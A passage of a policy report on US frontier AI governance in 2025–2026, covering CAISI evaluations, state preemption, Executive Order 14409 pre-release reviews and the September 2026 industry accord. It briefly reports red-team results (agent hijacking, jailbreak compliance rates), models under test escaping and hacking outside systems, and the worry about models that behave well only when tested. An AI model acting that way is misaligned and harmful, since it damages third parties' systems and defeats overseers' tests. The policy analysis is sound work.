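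The plan recommended that agencies look for federal rules to repeal and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reopen old cases that might burden AI companies. It left the decision to release a model openly or keep it closed "fundamentally up to the developer".

Even so, the plan made some proposals that Vance's speech gave no reason to expect. It included sections on AI interpretability and control research, better evaluations, the government's ability to respond to AI incidents, and keeping the government at the forefront of testing frontier models for national security risks. It also proposed that CAISI and the intelligence agencies gather information about foreign frontier projects.

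Karnofsky had suggested much the same in February 2023, but he wanted the intelligence partly to prevent a race, whereas the administration had already declared one and wanted the intelligence to help win it.

The plan also called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls, but the administration loosened the controls over the course of 2025. In May it scrapped a Biden rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world. In August it let Nvidia resume selling a weaker AI chip to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of a much stronger one.

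### What CAISI published in 2025

CAISI's largest public evaluation of the year compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported on 30 September that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best.

The differences in security were much larger. CAISI's testers tried to hijack AI agents with malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed such instructions 12 times as often as the leading American models did. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models. The 8 percent figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it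 covers only one technique and the British institute had got past every system's safeguards with more effort.

In December CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released the month before. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model when it was released. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved and come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

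| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Exploiting software flaws (CVE-Bench) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| Mathematics contest (SMT 2025) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

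Lutnick had responded to the September report by saying "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That was a reasonable summary of the hacking results, but in mathematics and science the best Chinese model was about level with the American ones by the end of the year. CAISI's staff chose their words more carefully than Lutnick did. Such measurements could calm a race as well as encourage one.

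CAISI continued the series in 2026. NIST reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent on a software test that CAISI had built, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent, but that the two models were only three points apart on a mathematics contest. NIST also reported that in a joint test by CAISI and the British institute, the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop the model from attempting to develop cyberattacks.

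All these models were already public when CAISI tested them, unlike the two in the 2024 joint reports. CAISI's detailed public reports in 2025 focused on Chinese models and included American ones mainly for comparison.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models. Supporters put the ban in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, where most others need 60 of 100 votes. Senate rules require everything in a budget bill to concern money, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition of receiving federal broadband funds.

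Preemption divided Republicans more than Democrats. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to oppose the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions but withdrew her support a day later. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

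The idea was less unpopular than the vote margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium after his deal collapsed, and many colleagues who favoured a national standard did the same to get the budget through. But the moratorium had a serious flaw, because it would have blocked state rules without putting any federal rules in their place. If the House version had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035.

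House Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption by attaching it to the annual defence bill. They gave up in early December for lack of support.

### The order of 11 December 2025

Trump then acted without Congress. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Order 14365, gave three reasons for opposing state AI laws. It argued that fifty different regimes make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups", that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some states regulate business beyond their own borders. Its example of forced bias was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination.

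An executive order cannot itself override a state law. Preemption requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised, and an executive order only instructs federal agencies. So Trump told several of them to look for ways to put pressure on the states:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court.
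- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on it would lose access to part of a federal broadband programme, as far as the law allowed.
- Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state ones.
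- The FTC had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that alter a model's truthful answers.

Trump also asked his advisers to draft a national law. It could not override state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centres, or the states' own use of AI.

Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how EPIC contested each later step on similar grounds.

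The administration's argument about start-ups is weak against the frontier laws, since SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put most of their duties on large companies. The concern about ideological bias hardly applies to a law on weapons and loss of control. On the objection that state laws reach beyond state borders, the Supreme Court in 2023 let California keep a ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, though nearly all the farms were in other states. The complaint about overlapping rules is stronger, because a large developer must already meet different deadlines for reporting incidents in California and New York, and more states may add their own.

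SB 53 was most exposed to the proposed federal reporting standard because it consists largely of reporting and disclosure requirements. It still took effect on schedule, three weeks after Trump signed the order. New York and Illinois later enacted their own laws, so the threat did not deter the states most interested in frontier AI.

### Colorado and the FTC

Colorado is the only clear case of a state retreating. Its 2024 law would have required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI for important decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a much lighter replacement that mostly requires companies to give people notice. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

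The lawsuits probably contributed, but they were not the only cause. Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the state had already postponed it once. The case is also weak evidence of how SB 53 would fare in court, because the two laws regulate different things.

The FTC missed its March 2026 deadline for the policy statement. On 1 July, its members voted 2 to 0 to ask for comments on a draft. According to the draft, a state that makes a model give less accurate answers is making its developer deceive customers, so a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind courts in any case, and the draft's theory would be hard to apply to a state law that requires a safety framework or an accident report.

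### The bills of 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for what it called a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center called them "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The draft would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).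 House Democrats rejected it within hours, as did unions and consumer groups. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

The leading bill at the end of November was the FRONTIER Act, also from Obernolte and Trahan. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The California, New York and Illinois laws cover these areas, and whether the bill would override them depends largely on whether "new" includes duties that states have already enacted. The bill would not affect laws that apply to everyone, so suits like the one California's attorney general brought against OpenAI should still be able to proceed.

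On 19 November, Trahan proposed what she calls "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force. If Congress required incident reports within 15 days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. The rule would be harder to apply to a state law with a short deadline but a narrow definition of an incident, because somebody would have to decide whether it was more protective than the federal law overall.

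Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. This improves the chances of Trahan's version, but a floor would still leave companies to follow the strictest state's law, and the administration wanted preemption mainly to end that. Trump's December order called for a national law to "forbid" conflicting state laws, and he can veto a bill that doesn't.

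Supporters of preemption have had to offer steadily more in exchange for it. In 2025 they offered no federal safety rules. By June 2026 they were offering audits twice a year, and Trahan would now let stronger state laws stand. None of these offers has yet become law.

### Whether 2025 restored the conditions of 2022

For a company deciding when to release a model, federal policy at the end of 2025 was much like it had been in August 2022. Federal law did not require companies to run safety tests, report on training or get permission, and NIST offered voluntary guidance. The Action Plan left the decision to release a model openly to its developer, so Magma, had it existed, could have made that choice itself. On the narrow question of model release, the minimal state role described federal policy better in 2025 than it had a year earlier.

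The resemblance is weaker in other respects. In 2022 the federal government had mostly not yet regulated frontier AI. In 2025 it had a policy against regulating it, and used lawsuits, broadband money and diplomacy to keep other governments from regulating it. Although the federal government asked little of its AI companies, its role was not minimal, because it sued Colorado and warned Europe on their behalf.

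The Action Plan recommended that the government buy language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The administration also wanted companies to build faster, spread American technology abroad and stay ahead of China. Biden's order had treated frontier models mainly as a possible danger that officials needed information about, while Trump's advisers treated them mainly as a national asset. Karnofsky had feared that governments would be too inclined towards competition, and in 2025 the American government made competition an explicit part of its AI policy.

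The measures that lasted were mostly those that did not depend on an executive order. The reporting duty existed only through one, and it ended in a day. The chip controls were based on a statute, a state legislature had passed SB 53, and CAISI was part of an established agency and did technical work that even this administration found useful. CAISI's survival mattered most for what came next, because in 2026 Trump changed course and signed Order 14409, on federal reviews of models before their release.

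## Federal review of models before release in 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than a year after publishing his deregulatory Action Plan. His advisers still opposed regulation in general, but they made an exception for models that are very good at hacking after Anthropic built one that spring and decided it was too dangerous to release to the public.

### The alarm over Claude Mythos Preview

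Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, reports that in the company's own tests the model found hidden software flaws faster and in greater numbers than any existing tool or human effort. A criminal could use such a model to look for ways into a bank, but the bank could also use it to find and repair the same flaws first. Anthropic therefore limited access to a small group of vetted companies for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

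The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury. They wanted the banks to take precautions against Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell linked the meeting to talks Anthropic had said it was having with the government about the model's uses in attack and defence.

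Karnofsky had listed publishing evidence about the risk among Magma's tasks. Anthropic published such evidence here, and two of the country's most senior economic officials immediately took it seriously, although the company was on poor terms with the administration. Earlier in the year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Gold recounts in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report from August, that the company had refused to lift its limits on military use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

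Anthropic's caution limited the danger only briefly. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities and Chinese developers were racing to catch up. By then, the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them, and Trump eventually signed an order roughly along those lines.

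The administration probably accepted the warning more readily because it concerned hacking. Hacking was already among the "demonstrable risks" in CAISI's mission, and protecting banks from it is an ordinary job of government. A warning that a model might be deceiving its developers would have been much harder for the administration to accept.

### CAISI's agreements of 5 May

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

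The agreements cover joint research and tests before and after release. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what the model can do instead of how often it refuses. CAISI may also test in classified environments, where officials can use secret knowledge of weapons or foreign hacking methods that they could not share with a company. Specialists from other agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce.

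By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that companies had not yet released. NIST did not say how many evaluations were of unreleased models. CAISI had also been testing Chinese models that anyone could download, so the total is better evidence of its experience with testing than of its oversight of releases. NIST mentioned "voluntary product improvements" but no duty to delay a release or repair a fault.

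A few days later the announcement disappeared from the agency's website, but the testing continued. Gold reports that the White House asked for the announcement's removal because it would conflict with an order Trump planned to sign.

### The draft Trump dropped

Trump dropped an earlier version of the order on 21 May. It would have given the government 90 days with a model before release, and the signed version cut this to 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The 90-day review would have been voluntary too, according to *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

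The reasons are known only from secondhand accounts. Your AI Reference's *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026) cites the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying that officials feared the draft would weaken the United States in its competition with China. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be had delayed the order for weeks.

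The worry about competition had some basis. Open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on the British hacking tests, so a company that waited 90 days for federal review could have lost a large part of its lead over them.

### What the order provides

Most of Order 14409 is about cyber defence. Trump directed agencies to protect their own computer systems and told the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse where companies and officials would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the rules for reviewing models.

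The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to choose a threshold. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model", a decision the NSA's director makes after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Trump's order contains no figure or example for the threshold.

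European and Californian law start from training compute, which is only a rough guide to danger. A threshold based on what a model can do would also cover a model that is good at hacking but was trained with little compute. However, developers can calculate their own training compute but cannot run secret tests, so the order lets them ask officials whether a model still under development would be covered.

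If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. Under the order, this period comes before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", though news reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release. The developer and the government choose these partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A bank or a power company might get the model before the public does, much as in Project Glasswing. Because 30 days is a maximum, giving officials access for a single weekend would also fit the order's wording.

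Trump expressly declined to create a licence. Nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. But section 5 preserves officials' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the reviews could miss dangers if they were too short, their criteria were too narrow, or major developers declined to take part. It also noted that the order relies on existing funds. Another gap is that access depends on a planned release, so a developer that kept a model for its own research would have no occasion to submit it.

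The law firm Skadden thought the framework might still lead to "more substantial federal oversight". Its *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggested that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

### Two interventions in June

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos with extra safeguards, in the second week of June. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). That phrase is broad enough to include Anthropic's own foreign staff. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer.

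The department used export controls, the same kind of law that restricts chip sales to China. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), Anthropic understood that officials believed someone had found a way around the safeguards. The company said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a single possible jailbreak. Amazon had already raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

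Anthropic accepted that government should be able to stop a dangerous release. It wanted the government to do so under a statute, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", Cyber Daily reported. In Congress, the Democrat Bennie Thompson complained of an "ad hoc approach" in which political appointees made decisions that belonged to experts. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, called the concern about hacking legitimate but warned against depriving American defenders of the best tools, according to Digital Health Insights.

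The department lifted the restrictions at the end of June, after weeks of talks during which Anthropic added cybersecurity safeguards, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

By then, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had approved. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed but said it did not want to release future models this way.

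CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had the green light for a wide release (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing was entirely up to companies. OpenAI said it had received a green light, according to Fortune, and it released the model on 9 July.

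The official described the order correctly, since it required nothing of OpenAI. But the Commerce Department had just forced the best models of OpenAI's main rival off the market, so a request from the White House carried more weight with the company than it would have in May.

### The framework of August

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but decided not to publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials showed the framework to a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, on 4 August.

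The tests and the threshold are classified, but the framework is not. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from unnamed people whom officials briefed.

Under the framework, a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment that few employees could enter, with detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the one they planned to release.

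The framework does not cover open-weight models for now. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they might include them later. The exemption pleases Nvidia, which develops open models, but it is hard to justify on security grounds because no developer can recall an open model after release. But most of the strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers are unlikely to submit them for U.S. review before release. Reviewing only American models would therefore do little to keep strong open models away from hackers.

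The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). In September the government released 132 pages of records with nearly everything of substance blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the National Cyber Director's office later refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

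### CAISI's restricted role

CAISI has the staff and agreements to test models, but the White House spent much of 2026 limiting what it could do in public. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced Burns.

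In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. According to Gold, the White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

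CAISI is also short of money. Gold reports that it has a staff of roughly 30 and less than $15 million a year. The British institute has more than three times the staff and almost six times the funding, according to Transformer. The difference shows in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable, which list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately, since much of its work is classified and it could not publish.

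### Who runs the reviews

Reports disagree about which agency is in charge, partly because they describe different months and different parts of the work.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reads the order as giving the NSA's director formal authority to decide which models it covers. OpenAI objected to the NSA's role within days. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wanted CAISI to run the evaluations because it had the necessary testing skills and already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic.

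The people who briefed Axios in August said that officials from various parts of the administration, rather than a single agency, would conduct the reviews. That month Gold found officials still divided. Some wanted to send the testing through the NSA, while others thought that only CAISI had enough suitable staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent agency, was managing the reviews.

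In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. By then the agency had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The article, which PBS News carried as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), said the arrangement raised concerns about the agency's independence.

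CAISI probably does most of the testing, while people in the White House decide what to do with the results. The events of June fit this account. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export directive, but that its findings had little influence on the decision. Bessent, Lutnick, chief of staff Susie Wiles and a few other advisers argued over what to do.

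The US government has capable experts but does not have to listen to them, and for part of 2026 it stopped them from telling anyone outside government what they had found. This is very different from IAIA's informal legitimacy. A task force that Trump set up in the autumn could change the arrangement again. Scott Kupor, one of its leaders, told Curi that the task force might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies.

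### The models reviewed so far

The government does not appear to have published a list of its reviews. The table includes the cases that companies or reporters have disclosed since June. The entry on GPT-6 Astra comes from Sam Altman's interview in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

| Model | Date | What is known | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | CAISI seems to have tested at least one of them days before the export directive; the government allowed access again after Anthropic added safeguards | Transformer, Fortune |
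| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | June and July | CAISI tested it while only approved partners had access | Axios |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | By 21 July | Google gave the government access before release | Forlini |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | By early September | Altman confirmed that the government had reviewed it before release | Axios |
| A leading Google model, unnamed | By early October | Sources said the Commerce Department's process had now covered Google | Curi |

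Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "critical" level of hacking ability, which is meant to bring stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Astra was a good test of whether a company would submit its most dangerous product for review, and OpenAI did submit it. Outsiders cannot judge the quality of the review because the government has released no results for the American models in the table.

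### Objections to secret criteria and a narrow test

Both advocates and skeptics of regulation criticized the framework's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, said the framework could not work if only tech companies knew what was in the rulebook. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who is wary of regulation, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's policy. Nolan (2026) quotes both in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

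Smaller companies that have not seen the framework cannot plan for a review, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported worries that they would not volunteer at all. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that officials had left most open-source developers out of the preview. Early access creates a similar problem for customers. A bank that gets a model weeks before its rivals can repair its systems first, and there are no public criteria for which banks qualify.

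The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the NSA's double role. The agency's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, and nobody outside can catch a mistake. The Federation proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. It also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would keep the tests secret and leave the final decision with the government, so the administration would lose little except time.

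A more basic weakness is that the order's benchmark covers only hacking. The Congressional Research Service saw it as continuing a shift toward security and away from AI safety, which includes whether a model's values match people's. According to Mitchell, Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions in the July attack by OpenAI's models. A test of hacking ability could have shown that the models were capable of the attack, but not that they would carry it out without being asked.

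Timing was also a problem, because the models escaped while OpenAI was testing them, and officials want to see versions that are nearly ready for release. Hacking tests offer some protection against misalignment, since a model that cannot break into other computers is less able to escape, but that protection shrinks as more models gain this ability. Gold quotes Paul Christiano, a former senior technical adviser at CAISI, who estimated a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. The order does not direct reviewers to examine those methods.

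### The case for secrecy and a voluntary process

Keeping the tests secret is easy to defend, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just under the threshold, and the questions might reveal what the NSA knows about breaking into computers. One critic, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none "to hide how the program works".

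Officials said the rest should stay private for national security reasons and because the document would keep changing. Neither reason is very convincing. The published order already sets out most of the procedure, and a hacker would gain nothing from learning how a hospital applies to become a trusted partner. Agencies also routinely revise guidance that is already public.

The arguments for a voluntary process are better. Kupor told Curi that fixed rules based on today's knowledge could have unintended consequences, which is close to Karnofsky's worry about "sticky" government rules. The administration also moved fast. Less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, officials had signed up three more developers, issued an order, tested GPT-5.6 and written a framework. The EU took more than five years to go from proposal to enforcement.

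Every company in the table cooperated, and Altman called the review of Astra "a productive process". He told Axios that it was voluntary, "but we of course did it". People at the leading companies had already said in May that they were working with the government to avoid what Axios called "more draconian steps". Then, in June, Anthropic lost its two best models for more than two weeks, which partly explains Altman's "of course". The companies' cooperation therefore does not show that developers would submit their models if they had nothing to fear from refusing. If one refuses, officials will probably have to let the release go ahead or use export controls again.

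## The September 2026 accord and the dispute over binding law

Order 14409 lets companies decide whether to submit a model for federal review. On 29 September 2026, almost four months after signing the order, Trump hosted the leaders of six AI companies at the White House, where they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge to set up checks on their own models. The accord followed a series of accidents in which models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. Trump called it "morally binding". Some members of Congress wanted legally binding rules, and their most ambitious bill would ban superintelligence.

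Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, although the term usually means AI far more capable than people. He signed an order the same day to put the term into official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The accord therefore concerns the frontier models that companies are training now.

### What the six companies signed

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign.

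Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control. It should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models do not get into other people's systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all these people and see that the company acts on them.

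The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into "laws or regulations", but the accord includes no timetable for that, no deadline for setting up the four layers, and no penalty for a company that never sets them up. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

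Large listed companies already organise their financial reporting in much the same way, with internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. But the law requires the outside audit, and the auditor follows accounting standards that took decades to write. Auditors of AI controls have no comparable standards yet, so much depends on what the companies agree at their meetings.

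The accord is only a page long, but its scope is broad. Its controls begin during training, so they would cover even a model that a company only uses internally. They also cover alignment, which the hacking benchmark under Order 14409 leaves out.

### The accord beside the 2022 plans

Most of the accord resembles what Magma, the imaginary company in Karnofsky and Cotra's 2022 scenarios, was already doing. The table compares the accord's clauses with the work the scenarios gave to Magma and to IAIA, an imaginary monitoring agency.

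| Accord of 2026 | Plans of 2022 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls during training and deployment | Magma works on alignment and security | Little |
| Internal team that checks the controls | In Cotra's story, Magma's researchers set the safety tests | Accord adds a second set of people |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | IAIA monitors companies | Auditor reports to the company's board; IAIA could also warn governments |
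| Independent board committee | No real counterpart | New |
| Regular meetings on standards | Magma explores deals with rivals; IAIA spreads safety findings | No neutral body between the companies |
| Possible laws later | Governments eventually turn companies' standards into regulations and treaties | Same order, no commitment |
| No equivalent | Leading companies promise not to build or deploy systems that fail agreed tests | Missing |

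The accord's most serious gap is that companies do not promise to withhold a model if its risks are too high. An auditor could find every control working properly on a model that is still too dangerous to release, and the company could release it without breaking the accord. The Seoul commitments of 2024 were stronger in this respect, because companies promised to stop if they could not keep risks below their own thresholds.

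OpenAI's leaders have since asked for something closer to Karnofsky's December 2022 sketch. On 30 November, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Brockman wanted AI labs to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards required before each increase in capability.

The board committee is the most useful addition. Karnofsky assumed that Magma's leaders were well-meaning, so his scenario had little need for anyone to restrain them. Basu recounts that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If such warnings go straight to independent directors, executives cannot suppress them as easily, though the directors may still accept the risk.

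Cotra's main worry is a model that behaves well in every test. A second team and an outside auditor would not help with this if both relied on the same kind of tests.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump named the leaders of a task force on AI, which he called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

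*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the task force has no statutory authority. It can advise the president and pressure companies, but it would need another agency's powers to compel them.

The group's members disagree about how much oversight the government should exercise. Curi reports that Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary model reviews. Michael and Sacks, who advises Trump from outside the group's leadership, worry that regulation would slow development or reduce competition among frontier companies. Kupor played down the split, telling Curi that everyone agreed with the president that "we need to win". Both camps can share that goal and still disagree about whether to delay a dangerous model.

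At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The group agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". It discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Bloomberg and relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

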